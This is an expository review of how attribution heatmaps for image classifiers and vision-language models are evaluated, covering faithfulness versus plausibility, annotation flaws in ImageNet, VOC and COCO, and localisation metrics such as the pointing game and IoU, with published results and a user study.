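# Benchmarks for evaluating explanation and attribution methods in vision and vision-language models

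## Attribution maps and what it means for one to be faithful

Attribution methods estimate how much each part of an input contributed to a machine learning model's output. For a photograph, this estimate is usually shown as a heatmap over the image, brightest where the pixels contributed most. Engineers use these heatmaps to look for models that reach the right answer from the wrong evidence, and a doctor may see one beside a computer's reading of a scan. Researchers have proposed dozens of attribution methods since the early 2010s, and two methods can give different heatmaps for the same image and model. Researchers have therefore also built datasets and metrics to test the heatmaps.

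### The models and their outputs

An image classifier is a function that takes an image and returns one number for each class on a fixed list, such as "goldfish" or "fireboat". Most classifiers are neural networks of one of two kinds. Convolutional networks pass small learned filters over the image, layer after layer. Vision transformers cut the image into small squares, called patches, and process each patch as one unit, or token. The raw number for class $c$ is its logit, $S_c$. A final step, the softmax, turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one:

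$$P_c = \frac{\exp S_c}{\sum_j \exp S_j}$$

The probability of "car" can rise because the "car" logit rises or because the logits of other classes fall. For this reason, *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) used logits to search for the image that a network scores highest for a class. The choice also affects explanations. Pixels that only lower the "truck" logit affect the probability of "car" but not its logit, so the probability and the logit can require different heatmaps.

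CLIP, a model that OpenAI released in 2021, has no fixed list of classes. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained an image encoder and a text encoder together on 400 million images and their accompanying texts from the internet. Each encoder turns its input into an embedding, a vector of numbers, and CLIP scores an image against a text by the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. For every batch of $N$ pairs, training pushed this similarity up for the $N$ true pairs and down for the $N^2 - N$ mismatched ones. To classify a picture, one writes each class name into a sentence such as "A photo of a {label}." and picks the sentence whose embedding $v_c$ lies closest to the image embedding $u$. With a learned scale $s$, the softmax gives probabilities as before:

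$$P_c = \frac{\exp(s \cos(u, v_c))}{\sum_j \exp(s \cos(u, v_j))}$$

This is zero-shot classification, because CLIP needs no labelled examples of the task. The wording of the sentences matters because they define the classes, and the name "crane" alone could mean a bird or a machine. An explanation of CLIP can target either the image's similarity to one sentence or the class probability, which also depends on the other classes. It can score the words of the sentence instead of the pixels.

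A generative vision-language model takes an image and a text, such as a question about the image, and writes an answer. The *ZAYA1-VL-8B Technical Report* (2026) describes the standard design, in which a vision encoder turns the image into visual tokens and a small connector network maps these into the embedding space of a language model. The language model processes the visual tokens $v$ together with the question tokens $x$, computes a logit for every word or word piece in its vocabulary, and selects one. It appends that token to the sequence and repeats the step, so each new token $y_t$ comes from a distribution $p(y_t \mid v, x, y_{<t})$ that depends on the image, the question and the answer so far. Each token therefore has its own score to explain, and some tokens depend little on the image. *DEX-AR* (Bousselham, Boggust and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "The young woman is wearing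 a floral dress", where "woman", "floral" and "dress" refer to the picture while "the" and "is" mostly serve grammar. A heatmap for the whole answer needs a rule for weighting the tokens, so any test of that heatmap also tests the rule.

### Attribution maps and the methods that produce them

An attribution map scores how much each pixel, patch or word contributed to a given output of a model. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) defines an attribution for a network $F$, an input $x = (x_1, \ldots, x_n)$ and a reference input $x'$ as a vector $(a_1, \ldots, a_n)$, where $a_i$ is the contribution of $x_i$ to $F(x)$. The reference is needed because measuring a pixel's contribution means comparing the image with one in which that pixel is somehow absent. Papers usually call the reference a baseline; "replacement value" is a plainer name for whatever fills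 a removed pixel, such as black, blur or noise. Each map is specific to one output, so a photograph of a cat and a dog should have separate maps for "cat" and "dog".

Gradient methods measure how sensitive the output is to each pixel. Simonyan and colleagues approximated the network near the given image by a linear function and took the size of each pixel's coefficient, which is the derivative of the class logit with respect to that pixel. The derivative can vanish where the pixel plainly mattered. In an example from Sundararajan and colleagues, a one-variable network rises from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1 at $x = 1$ and is flat from there on, so at $x = 2$ the gradient is zero. Their own method, Integrated Gradients, accumulates the gradient along the straight line from the reference to the input:

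$$a_i = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha (x - x'))}{\partial x_i} \, d\alpha$$

The scores then add up to $F(x) - F(x')$, and in the example the variable receives the full credit of 1.

Grad-CAM (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) works on the last convolutional layer of a network instead of on the pixels. That layer holds a set of feature maps $A^k$, each recording where some learned pattern occurs in the image. The method averages the gradient of the class score over each feature map to get a weight $\alpha_k^c$, then keeps the positive part of the weighted sum, $\mathrm{ReLU}(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k)$. The result is a coarse grid, 14 by 14 cells for VGG and AlexNet, which is then stretched to the size of the image.

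Masking methods hide parts of the image and record how the output changes. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) moved a grey square across the image and plotted the probability of the correct class for each position, a procedure known as occlusion. *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) runs the model on many randomly masked copies of the image and scores each pixel by the average output over the copies that left it visible. In *Explaining by Removing*, Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) found 26 methods that work by simulating the removal of features. These methods differ in how they remove a feature, which behaviour of the model they measure, and how they condense the measurements into a score.

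In each layer of a transformer, attention weights determine how much information a token takes in from each of the other tokens, and many researchers have read these weights as a heatmap. Attention rollout combines them by multiplying the averaged attention matrices of all layers. Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2020) observed in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* that rollout returns the same map for every class, because its calculation does not refer to a class. Their alternative starts from the chosen class, passes relevance scores back through the layers, multiplies them by gradients and discards the negative part.

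### Faithfulness and plausibility

The standard definitions of faithfulness and plausibility come from research on natural language processing. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) calls an explanation faithful to the degree that it reflects how the model reached its output, and plausible to the degree that it convinces people. An explanation can have one of these properties and entirely lack the other.

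Petsiuk and colleagues illustrate faithfulness with a photograph of a car on a road. Suppose a classifier labels it "car" because of the asphalt and lane markings, which nearly always accompanied cars in its training pictures. The faithful map then highlights the road, even though most people would expect it to highlight the car. A map that highlighted the car would look better but be wrong. The faithful map reveals a flaw in the classifier, which might otherwise go unnoticed until someone showed it an empty road.

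People can't tell from a photograph alone which parts of it a given network relies on. Selvaraju and colleagues trained a network to tell doctors from nurses using pictures from an image search, in which 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. Grad-CAM maps highlighted faces and hairstyles. These features are implausible evidence of a person's profession, but they fit the network's mistakes, which included classing several female doctors as nurses and male nurses as doctors. Other networks do use the object named by the label. When Zeiler and Fergus covered the face of a Pomeranian, the probability of "pomeranian" fell sharply and the top label became "tennis ball", for a ball elsewhere in the picture.

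Mistaking a persuasive explanation for a faithful one can do harm. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who is given a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, with a persuasive but unfaithful explanation. They think this may be the worst case, because the judge takes the explanation for the model's actual reasons. They also show that an explanation can help its users without being faithful. In their hypothetical example, a system highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. People would soon learn which predictions to trust, even though the highlights had nothing to do with the predictions.

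Perfect faithfulness is not a realistic standard. Selvaraju and colleagues remark that a fully faithful explanation of a deep network would arguably be a description of the whole network, which nobody could read. Any map simple enough to be useful leaves something out, so it will mislead on some inputs. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that researchers should measure degrees of faithfulness for particular models and kinds of input, rather than repeatedly proving that methods are not strictly faithful.

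In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) turn faithfulness into two testable conditions. The first, agreement, requires the scores to predict, within a set tolerance, how the output changes when the input is altered. The second, validity, requires the altered inputs to be of a kind that the model encountered in training. They argue for models designed to meet both conditions, so they have a stake in the failure of methods applied after training, but the diagnosis is useful in itself. Gradients may fail on agreement because they give only the effect of a minute change to a pixel, which may differ greatly from the effect of removing it. The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) nevertheless describes a pixel with a large gradient as one the network is "looking at". Masking may fail on validity because a photograph with a grey square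 in it is out-of-distribution, meaning unlike the training data, for a network trained only on whole photographs, and the output may change for that reason alone.

### Why there is no answer key

A classifier's accuracy is simple to measure because people have labelled the test images. Attribution maps usually have no corresponding ground truth, meaning a known correct answer to score against. Training adjusts millions of weights until the network predicts the labels correctly, without recording which pixels the network uses. Everything inside the network can be inspected, but the weights are not a list of reasons. People cannot supply the correct answer either because, as Jacovi and Goldberg point out, anyone who understood the model well enough to mark the correct pixels would not need the explanation.

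Errors in an attribution map are hard to trace. If a map highlights a patch of sky in a picture of a dog, the method may have failed, or the model may depend on the sky. Covering the sky to find out adds a third possibility, that the model is reacting to an unnatural image. Sundararajan and colleagues reported that they could not think of an empirical test that separated these possibilities, so they turned to axioms that a good method should satisfy.

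Axioms do not provide a ground truth for attribution, however. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of $\min(x_1, x_2)$, with reference $(0, 0)$ and input $(1, 3)$. Integrated Gradients assigns the whole change in output to $x_1$, because it is the smaller value along the path from reference to input. The Shapley value, a rule from game theory that averages over every order of switching the variables on, assigns half to each. They call the preference for one result over the other somewhat subjective. The correct attribution is disputed even though the function is known exactly, so part of the difficulty is in defining "contribution", and a complete understanding of the network would not remove it. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) advised researchers not to claim faithfulness until the question of ground truth was answered. It remains unanswered,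 and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes faithfulness as an open validation problem, with proxy tests that rest on different assumptions and can reach different conclusions.

Researchers have found four ways to evaluate an attribution map without ground truth for what the network relied on. One is to compare the map with human annotations, for example by checking whether its highest point falls inside a box around a car. If the network recognizes the car by the road, a faithful map highlights the road and fails this test, which measures plausibility rather than faithfulness unless the network relied on the annotated object. Another is to remove or restore pixels in order of their scores and measure how the output changes, as the deletion and insertion metrics do. The map of the road does well on this test if covering the road lowers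 the score for "car", but the covered image may be out-of-distribution.

Training on incomplete images addresses that weakness, because a picture with its road removed then resembles the network's training data. However, the retrained network may no longer be the one we wanted to explain, and the shape of the missing region can itself reveal the class, a problem known as mask leakage. The remaining approach is to build cases where the answer is known beforehand. If two classes of pictures differ only in the road, a network that tells them apart must be using the road. This provides real ground truth, but for an artificial task, and a method that succeeds there may still fail on ordinary photographs.

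## What ImageNet, MS COCO and similar datasets contain

Most tests of attribution maps use photographs from ImageNet, PASCAL VOC or MS COCO. Researchers built these datasets to train and compare object recognition systems, and people annotated the photographs with the names and positions of the objects in them. The annotations don't show what a model uses, so a test that checks an attribution map against them has to assume that the model relied on the annotated object.

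### ImageNet

ImageNet holds more than 14 million images, sorted by the nouns of WordNet, a database of English words. Explanation tests nearly always use the subset made for ILSVRC, a yearly competition. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes how this subset was built. The 2012 version has 1,000 classes, 120 of them dog breeds. It contains 1,281,167 training images, 50,000 validation images (50 per class) and 100,000 test images. The organisers kept the test labels secret, so researchers mostly evaluate explanations on the validation set.

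Each image in ImageNet's 1,000-class dataset has one label. The organisers found candidate images by entering the name of a class, its synonyms and their translations into image search engines. Crowd workers then read a definition of the class and selected the candidates that contained it. Some classes required more votes per image than others, so an image needed more votes to be accepted as "Burmese cat" than as "cat". Workers judged one proposed class at a time and never chose among all 1,000. When the organisers checked 1,500 test images themselves, they found 5 wrong labels.

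Every validation image also has bounding boxes, which are rectangles drawn tightly around each object of the labelled class. The validation set has 64,058 boxes, and about 40% of the training images have boxes too. One worker drew a box, another checked that it was tight, and a third checked that every object of the class had one. Objects of other classes have no boxes, so in a picture labelled "desk", the keyboard has none, even though "computer keyboard" is also an ImageNet class.

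### Masks for ImageNet images

A segmentation mask marks only the object's own pixels, whereas a box around a dog also includes some of the grass. Guillaumin and colleagues published the older set of ImageNet masks, ImageNet-Segmentation, in 2014. According to *[Re] Improving Interpretation Faithfulness for Vision Transformers* (2025), it has 4,276 images from 445 classes and 6,225 masks, which separate only foreground from background.

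*LeGrad* (2024), a paper on explaining vision transformers, describes the standard test on these images. It computes a heatmap for the correct class or, for a vision-language model, for the text "A photo of a [class]". It then keeps the pixels that score above 0.5 and compares the resulting shape $A$ with the mask $B$. One of the measures is intersection over union:

$$\mathrm{IoU} = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

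This is 1 if the shapes coincide and 0 if they do not overlap. The cut-off affects the result, because a map can rank the pixels correctly and still give too few of them a score above 0.5.

ImageNet-S is a larger dataset that Gao, Li and colleagues (2021) built, in *Large-scale Unsupervised Semantic Segmentation*, to test whether programs can learn to outline objects without human labels. They dropped classes that have no clear outline, such as "bookshop" and "valley", which left 919. They drew masks for 39,842 images from the ILSVRC validation set and divided these into 12,419 validation and 27,423 test images. Annotators traced the objects with 400 to 500 points per image. They covered every object from the 919 classes, not only the one named by the original label, and marked unclear areas to be excluded from scoring. The masks are precise, with an average IoU of 98.7% between those drawn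 by four people who annotated the same 100 images.

Objects in ImageNet-S tend to lie near the centre of the image, and Gao and colleagues saw the same tendency in MS COCO. A heatmap with a bright blob in the middle can therefore do well in a localisation test without any information about the model. *How explainable are adversarially-robust CNNs?* (Nourelahi, Kotthoff and colleagues, 2022) cites a result in which a Gaussian blob reached about 52% localisation accuracy on ImageNet, so a method that scores 60% on the same test is only about 8 points better than the blob.

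### PASCAL VOC and MS COCO

PASCAL VOC began as a yearly competition in 2005 and served as the model for ILSVRC. It has 20 everyday classes, from aeroplane to television, with over 27,000 boxed objects in about 11,000 images. Almost 7,000 of the objects also have masks. Explanation papers use different versions of it. Petsiuk and colleagues used the 2007 test images for the pointing game, which counts a hit if the highest point of a map falls inside a box. *Deep Integrated Explanations* (2023) compared maps with the masks for 1,449 validation images from the 2012 version. An object in the average VOC class fills 24.1% of the image, compared with 35.8% in ILSVRC, so a random point is less likely to score a hit in VOC.

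MS COCO (Common Objects in Context) shows objects in ordinary surroundings. Lin, Maire and colleagues (2014), in *Microsoft COCO*, searched the photo site Flickr for pairs such as "dog + car" because a search for "dog" alone tends to return a large dog in the centre of the picture. Their images contain on average 7.7 annotated objects from 3.5 categories. Only 10% show a single category, compared with over 60% in VOC and in the ImageNet images they examined.

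MS COCO has 328,000 images and 91 categories, but the 2014 release has masks for only 80 of those categories. The creators left out "street sign", for example, because it was ambiguous and hard to label. The 2014 release has 82,783 training images and 40,504 validation images. The 2017 version splits the same number of images into 118,287 for training and 5,000 for validation, as *NamedMask* (2022) reports.

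For MS COCO, Lin and colleagues had eight workers name the categories in each image and eight mark the individual objects. One worker then traced each object as a polygon, and three to five others judged the outline. In a dense group, such as a truckload of bananas, workers outlined 10 to 15 objects and marked the rest as one "crowd" area.

Each COCO image also has five human-written captions, which makes the dataset useful for testing CLIP. In a retrieval test, a model has to find an image's caption among thousands, or the image that goes with a caption. Researchers usually run this test on the Karpathy split, which sets aside 5,000 images and their 25,000 captions for testing. These are not the same 5,000 images as the 2017 validation set. The usual score, Recall@1, is the share of queries for which the model ranks a labeled match first. To test an explanation, researchers can remove the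 pixels that an attribution map ranks highest and measure how far this score falls.

### Object positions are not model evidence

The ILSVRC organisers added a localisation task in 2011 to test whether systems had learned what an object looks like rather than its surroundings. A system can fail this test and still label images correctly. For MS COCO, Lin and colleagues chose scenes in which many objects are too small or ambiguous to identify without context. For such an object, a faithful attribution map of a good model should highlight pixels outside the object's segmentation mask.

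Some direct evidence indicates that current models use an object's surroundings. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) drew new bounding boxes for the ImageNet validation set and gave eight models only the largest boxed object from each image. Accuracy was 5.6 to 11 percentage points lower than with the whole image. The strongest classifier, EVA-02, dropped from 91.4% to 80.6%. Cropping also changes the object's apparent size, which may account for part of the loss.

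Some researchers acknowledge the gap between localisation and faithfulness. For this reason, Li, Du and colleagues (2023) left the available ImageNet masks out of *M4*, their benchmark for attribution methods. *Deep Integrated Explanations* concedes that better segmentation need not mean better explanation, but includes the mask tests to allow comparison with earlier work. Its COCO test also has a more specific problem, because it makes a map for the class the model predicts but counts all annotated objects as correct. In a photograph of a person walking a dog, a map for "dog" that highlights only the dog loses points for leaving out the person.

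### Several objects under one ImageNet label

In *Are we done with ImageNet?*, Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020) used classification models to propose additional labels for the validation images. They kept the original label where all the models agreed with it. Five people then judged each proposed label for the remaining 24,889 images. About 29% of the re-annotated images had either several objects or an object with two synonymous labels, such as "sunglass" and "sunglasses".

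Estimates of how many images in the whole validation set have several valid labels depend on how thoroughly annotators search for objects. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020) found objects from two or more classes in over a fifth of the images it examined. Volkov and colleagues found that 33.3% of images had several valid labels, the highest figure so far. They attribute the high figure to their initial instructions, which asked annotators to label every object they could find, however small.

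Volkov and colleagues judged about 12% of the original ImageNet labels wrong, including those of the 3.8% of images that show no object from any ImageNet class. The organisers found only 0.3% wrong in their own check. Part of the difference probably comes from the original labelling procedure, because a label can look right by itself but wrong beside the alternatives. Beyer and colleagues give the example of a school bus labelled "passenger car". The 12% figure also depends partly on how Volkov and colleagues revised the definitions of some classes.

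These errors distort localisation tests that compare an explanation of the model's own prediction with the box for the original label. If a classifier predicts "computer keyboard" for the picture labelled "desk", a faithful map of the keyboard can count as a failure. Explaining the labelled class instead does not remove every difficulty. More than 75% of the pictures that show a desktop computer also show a monitor, a keyboard and a desk. Beyer and colleagues calculated that a model choosing at random among the valid labels would match the original label "desktop computer" 30% of the time. Two strong models matched it 71% of the time, so they had apparently learned which pictures tended to receive that label. A faithful map would show the cue they used, which no box or mask marks.

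### Imprecise masks and missing objects in MS COCO

Singh, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Object Detectors with COCO*, inspected thousands of COCO masks and found that the polygons follow curved edges only roughly. The drawing tool could not cut holes, so the mask of a cup includes the gap inside its handle. They refined the masks with a segmentation model and checked the validation set by hand, which gave them nearly 2,000 masks with holes that the originals lacked. They also found 410 pairs of almost identical masks, many of which gave one object two labels, such as "chair" and "couch" for an armchair.

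Most of the original masks had the right general shape, and their median IoU with the refined versions was only slightly below 1. Errors of this size should matter little for attribution maps, which are often much coarser. For example, a Grad-CAM map with 14 by 14 cells cannot show the gap inside a cup's handle.

Unannotated objects are a bigger problem. A pointing test counts a map of the class "apple" as wrong if it peaks on an apple that nobody annotated. In *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026) re-annotated the COCO validation images, with at least 11 people judging the class of each object. They counted 51,487 objects, 40% more than the 36,781 in the original annotations. For VOC 2012 the increase was 8.6%. Many of the additional COCO objects were small or belonged to groups that the original annotators had marked as one. When Penquitt and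 colleagues counted only objects at least 40 pixels high with a confident class label, the number missing from COCO fell from 16,219 to 2,685, or 7.3% of the number originally annotated.

Correcting the annotations sometimes changes how models rank. Penquitt and colleagues found that the ranking of object detectors stayed largely the same. Singh and colleagues, who scored outlines instead of boxes, found that detectors with sharper outlines moved up. *RePOPE* (2025) corrected a COCO-based test of whether models report absent objects, and the ranking changed considerably. All three studies ranked models, not attribution methods, so they do not show how much annotation errors affect comparisons of explanations.

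### Captions that fit but count as wrong

The COCO retrieval test treats a caption as correct only for the image it was written for. "A man that is standing up and has a tennis racquet" fits many COCO photographs, but a model gets credit for just one of them. *ECCV Caption* (Chun, Kim and colleagues, 2022) measured how many correct matches the test misses, using 1,332 captions and 1,261 images from the test set. Crowd workers judged the five best matches for each caption and image from each of five models, including CLIP. With matches from an earlier study added, each caption had 8.5 correct images on average instead of 1, and each image had 17.9 correct captions instead of 5. About 97% of COCO's original matches were correct, but they included only 21% of the correct captions workers confirmed for an image and 14% of the correct images for a caption.

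The new set is also incomplete because workers judged only pairs that a model had proposed. Chun and colleagues showed that the choice of proposing models can favour some of the models under test, so they used five. Across 25 models, the ranking by their new measure agreed only moderately with one of the usual Recall@1 rankings (rank correlation 0.47). They changed both the annotations and the scoring formula, so the missing matches explain only part of that difference.

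When captions that fit an image are not labelled as matches, a fall in retrieval accuracy is hard to interpret in an explanation test. For example, if the highlighted pixels are removed from a photograph of a tennis player, CLIP may choose "A tennis player swinging a racket at a ball", a caption written for another photograph. This counts as an error, so the score falls as if CLIP could no longer recognise tennis, even though it still does.

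### How the choice of images changes a test

Some attribution methods run the model thousands of times per image, so few studies explain all 50,000 validation images. Li and colleagues used 5,000, five from each class, to save computation. *[Re] Improving Interpretation Faithfulness for Vision Transformers* drew 4,000 at random for the same reason and warns that its results are not fully representative. Using a random sample makes the overall average only modestly less precise. If a method scores a hit on about half the images, the 95% margin of error is about 1.4 percentage points with 5,000 images and 2.2 with 2,000. But five images per class are too few to show whether a method works for a particular class.

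Filtering the images can change what a test measures. Nourelahi and colleagues removed images with more than one bounding box to exclude ambiguous pictures with several objects. Because ILSVRC boxes mark only the labelled class, this removes a picture of two desks but keeps one of a desk with a keyboard and a mouse. A filter based on the ImageNet-S masks would come closer to the aim. Nourelahi and colleagues also removed images whose box filled more than half the picture, since large objects do little to separate good maps from bad ones. This makes the test harder, and its scores are not comparable with scores on the full set.

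They then ran their tests on 2,000 random images from the remainder and, separately, on 2,000 images that the models classified correctly. Using only correctly classified images avoids looking for evidence of a class that the model rejected. But it also excludes images where the model was right and the label was wrong, as well as the model's mistakes, which are often why people want an explanation, as with the network that confused doctors and nurses.

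The correctly classified images also differed between architectures. For each architecture, Nourelahi and colleagues chose images that both the ordinary network and a version trained to resist deliberately altered images had classified correctly. The resistant version of AlexNet, an early convolutional network, classifies only 40% of ImageNet images correctly, so the images chosen for AlexNet are probably easier than average. Differences between architectures on these sets may therefore come partly from the images. The comparison between ordinary and resistant networks gave similar results on the random images, so choosing only correctly classified images does not explain those results.

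| Dataset | Annotation | Usual explanation test | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (ILSVRC 2012), validation set | 50,000 images in 1,000 classes; one label each, with boxes for that class | Deletion and insertion; pointing game and box overlap | A third of images have several valid labels, and about 12% of labels are wrong |
| ImageNet-Segmentation | 4,276 images in 445 classes; foreground masks | Overlap of a thresholded map with the mask | Masks do not distinguish between classes |
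| ImageNet-S, validation set | 12,419 images in 919 classes; a mask for each class present | Localisation against masks | Objects lie near the centre, which favours centred maps |
| PASCAL VOC | 20 classes; boxes, with masks for some images | Pointing game; mask overlap | Few classes, and versions differ between papers |
| MS COCO, objects | 80 categories; a mask for each object | Pointing game; mask overlap | Many small objects lack annotations, and context often matters |
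| MS COCO, captions (Karpathy split) | 5,000 test images with five captions each | Change in retrieval accuracy after pixel removal | Most fitting image-caption pairs count as wrong |

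## Tests against human annotations and human users

The most direct way to check an attribution map is to compare it with a box or mask that people drew around the labelled object. Researchers use several scores for this comparison, and different kinds of map do well on different scores. Researchers have also given people the maps and measured whether their decisions improved.

### How localisation is scored

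The pointing game uses only the highest-scoring pixel of a map. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2016), in *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop*, introduced it to compare methods on crowded scenes. They asked each method for a map of a class that was present in the image, and counted a hit if the peak lay on any annotated object of that class. The score for a class is

$$\mathrm{Acc} = \frac{\text{hits}}{\text{hits} + \text{misses}}$$

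and the final score is the mean over classes. They widened each object by 15 pixels so that coarse maps could compete more fairly. Because the test supplies the class, a method has to point at the object even if the network failed to recognise it.

The energy-based pointing game uses the whole map. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Score-CAM*, defined it as the share of the map's total score that falls inside the object's box $B$. With non-negative pixel scores $a_i$, this is

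$$E = \frac{\sum_{i \in B} a_i}{\sum_i a_i}$$

Wang and colleagues measured the share of each attribution map's total score that fell inside the object's bounding box. A uniform map would score the share of the image that the box covers, so they used 500 ImageNet images whose box filled no more than half the picture. Their own method, Score-CAM, put 63.7% of its score inside the box, compared with 48.1% for Grad-CAM and 36.3% for RISE, the lowest of the eight methods tested.

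RISE's result may be low partly because it gives each pixel an average class probability, which is rarely zero even in the background, and these small values add up. *Towards Better Explanations of Class Activation Mapping* (2021) first rescales each map so that its lowest score is zero. On 1,000 random ImageNet images, it measured 51.1% for Score-CAM and 47.8% for Grad-CAM, a gap of about 3 points instead of 16. The two studies also used different images, so the rescaling may not explain the whole change.

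Overlap metrics ask whether the map covers the object. Most of them first apply a cut-off, which leaves a highlighted region $A$ to compare with the annotated region $B$. Intersection over union (IoU) divides the area the two share by the area they cover together. Pixel accuracy is the share of all $N$ pixels that the map puts on the correct side of the object's outline:

$$\mathrm{PA} = \frac{|A \cap B| + N - |A \cup B|}{N}$$

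Pixel accuracy is generous when objects are small. If an object fills a tenth of the image, a map that highlights nothing scores 90%.

Average precision avoids choosing a single cut-off. It lowers the cut-off step by step through the scores in the map. At each step $k$ it computes the precision $P_k = |A \cap B| / |A|$, which is the share of highlighted pixels that belong to the object, and the recall $R_k = |A \cap B| / |B|$, which is the share of the object that is highlighted. It then sums

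$$\mathrm{AP} = \sum_k (R_k - R_{k-1}) \, P_k$$

starting from $R_0 = 0$. The result depends only on the order of the pixels, so adding a constant to every score changes nothing.

### A sharp map against a broad map

In an example image of 4 by 4 pixels, the object covers six pixels. A sharp map gives one object pixel a score of 1 and every other pixel 0. A broad map gives all six object pixels 0.8, but it also gives 1 to one background pixel beside the object and 0.6 to another. The cut-off for IoU and pixel accuracy is 0.5.

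| Metric | Sharp map | Broad map |
|---|---|---|
| Pointing game | hit | miss |
| Energy inside the object | 100% | 75% |
| Intersection over union | 0.17 | 0.75 |
| Pixel accuracy | 69% | 88% |
| Average precision | 0.48 | 0.86 |

The sharp map scores higher on both pointing games but lower on all three overlap metrics. Adding 0.1 to every pixel would cut its energy score from 100% to 62% without changing the order of the pixels.

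Zhang and colleagues found the same reversal with real maps. Their method, Excitation Backprop, has a contrastive version that subtracts a map for "not elephant" from the map for "elephant", which keeps only the most distinctive parts. With the GoogleNet network, the contrastive version scored 85.1% in the pointing game on VOC, and the plain version scored 79.3%. But in drawing a box around the main object in ImageNet images, the contrastive version failed on 57.0% of images and the plain version on 38.7%. A box counted as a failure if its IoU with the annotated box was 0.5 or less.

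The choice of score can still change which current method ranks higher. In *DAVE*, Wróbel, Gairola and colleagues (2026) tested explanations of a vision transformer on ImageNet with the energy-based game and the grid pointing game, a variant usually played on a mosaic of several images. LeGrad scored higher than AttnLRP on the energy-based game (80.1% to 60.8%) but lower on the grid pointing game (47.7% to 58.4%).

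### RISE and CAM in the pointing game

Petsiuk and colleagues compared RISE with older methods on VOC and MS COCO in 2018. One of these was class activation mapping (CAM), the forerunner of Grad-CAM. CAM needs access to the network's internals and works only on certain architectures, whereas RISE needs only the network's outputs. The table gives their pointing-game scores in percent. The first row, which Zhang and colleagues measured, gives the score for always pointing at the centre of the image.

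| Method | VOC, ResNet50 | COCO, ResNet50 | VOC, VGG16 | COCO, VGG16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image centre | 69.5 | 27.7 | 69.5 | 27.7 |
| Gradient | 65.8 | 30.4 | 76.0 | 37.1 |
| Contrastive Excitation Backprop | 89.2 | 57.4 | 80.0 | 49.6 |
| CAM | 90.6 | 58.4 | – | – |
| RISE | 88.9 | 55.6 | 87.3 | 50.7 |

RISE scored highest on VGG16 and slightly below CAM on ResNet50. On VOC, the gradient maps for ResNet50 did worse than a baseline that always picks the image centre.

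Every method scored far lower on COCO than on VOC, mainly because COCO's scenes are more crowded and its objects smaller. Some methods also produce maps too coarse for small objects; CAM's maps had only seven cells along the shorter side of the image. Zhang and colleagues also scored COCO more strictly, using object masks instead of the boxes they used for VOC, and a peak in the corner of a box may lie outside the object.

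To remove the easy cases, they also scored a difficult subset, in which the objects of the class filled less than a quarter of the image and another class was present. On this subset, the image centre scored 42.6% on VOC and 19.4% on COCO, so COCO was still harder. COCO is also more informative for comparing methods, because CAM beat the image centre by 31 points on COCO and by 21 on VOC.

### When the model uses the background

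The main objection to all these scores is that they count a faithful map as a miss when the network uses evidence outside the object, as it may do. One example is the classifier that used the road to recognise cars. Zhang and colleagues show a probable case among their own failures. Their map for "sink" highlighted the faucet, and their map for "skis" highlighted the ski poles. They explain that these things often appear together in the training images. If the network did use the faucet as evidence of a sink, the pointing game marked a correct map as wrong.

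Petsiuk and colleagues, who raised the objection themselves, replied that a good explanation should score highly if the network has learned to rely on objects. This is reasonable, but it requires evidence, independent of the maps being tested, of what the network relies on.

When Volkov and colleagues cropped ImageNet images to the largest boxed object, the strongest classifier still labelled most of them correctly, so the box usually contains enough evidence for the right label. This does not show that the network used only the box when given the whole image, since in a photograph of a car on a road, either the car or the road may be enough to produce the right label.

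The pointing game can distort a ranking of methods if the network relies on the background in even a small share of images. Suppose a network relies on the object in 95 of 100 photographs and on the background in the other five. A perfectly faithful method would score 95%, while a program that finds the main object would score 100%. CAM led RISE on VOC by only 1.7 points, which is too little to show which method was more faithful to ResNet50.

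The reply also works better for pointing games than for overlap. A network that recognises a dog by its ears is relying on the object, so a faithful map of the ears scores a hit in a pointing game, but the map has a low IoU with a mask of the whole dog.

If independent evidence shows that a model relies on the object, a low pointing score is good evidence against an attribution method. A high score is weaker evidence for the method, because even pointing to the centre of every image scores 69.5% on VOC.

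### Do localisation scores predict usefulness?

A localisation score could still be worth having if it predicted which maps help people. Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, tested this with 320 lay participants. Each saw a photograph, the label that a ResNet-34 classifier had given it, and the classifier's confidence. The participant then judged whether the label was correct. Some received nothing more, while others also saw one kind of explanation:

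- a heatmap from Grad-CAM, or from Extremal Perturbation, which searches for the small set of pixels that best supports the label;
- a heatmap from a program that finds the most eye-catching object and knows nothing about the classifier;
- the three most similar training images with the same label.

Half the participants judged images of everyday ImageNet classes, and half judged images of dog breeds. Each set had 450 images: 150 that the classifier labelled correctly, 150 that it mislabelled, and 150 that the researchers had subtly altered to fool it. Each participant's score came from 30 images. The table shows the average accuracy in percent.

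| Shown with the label and confidence | ImageNet | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 72.4 | 61.7 |
| Grad-CAM | 72.6 | 60.6 |
| Extremal Perturbation | 73.9 | 56.7 |
| Eye-catching object | 72.1 | 61.7 |
| Three similar training images | 76.1 | 57.2 |

On ImageNet, people did about as well with a heatmap that did not depend on the classifier as with the other two, and the differences among the three were not statistically significant. On dog breeds, people did significantly worse with Extremal Perturbation or the similar images than with no explanation.

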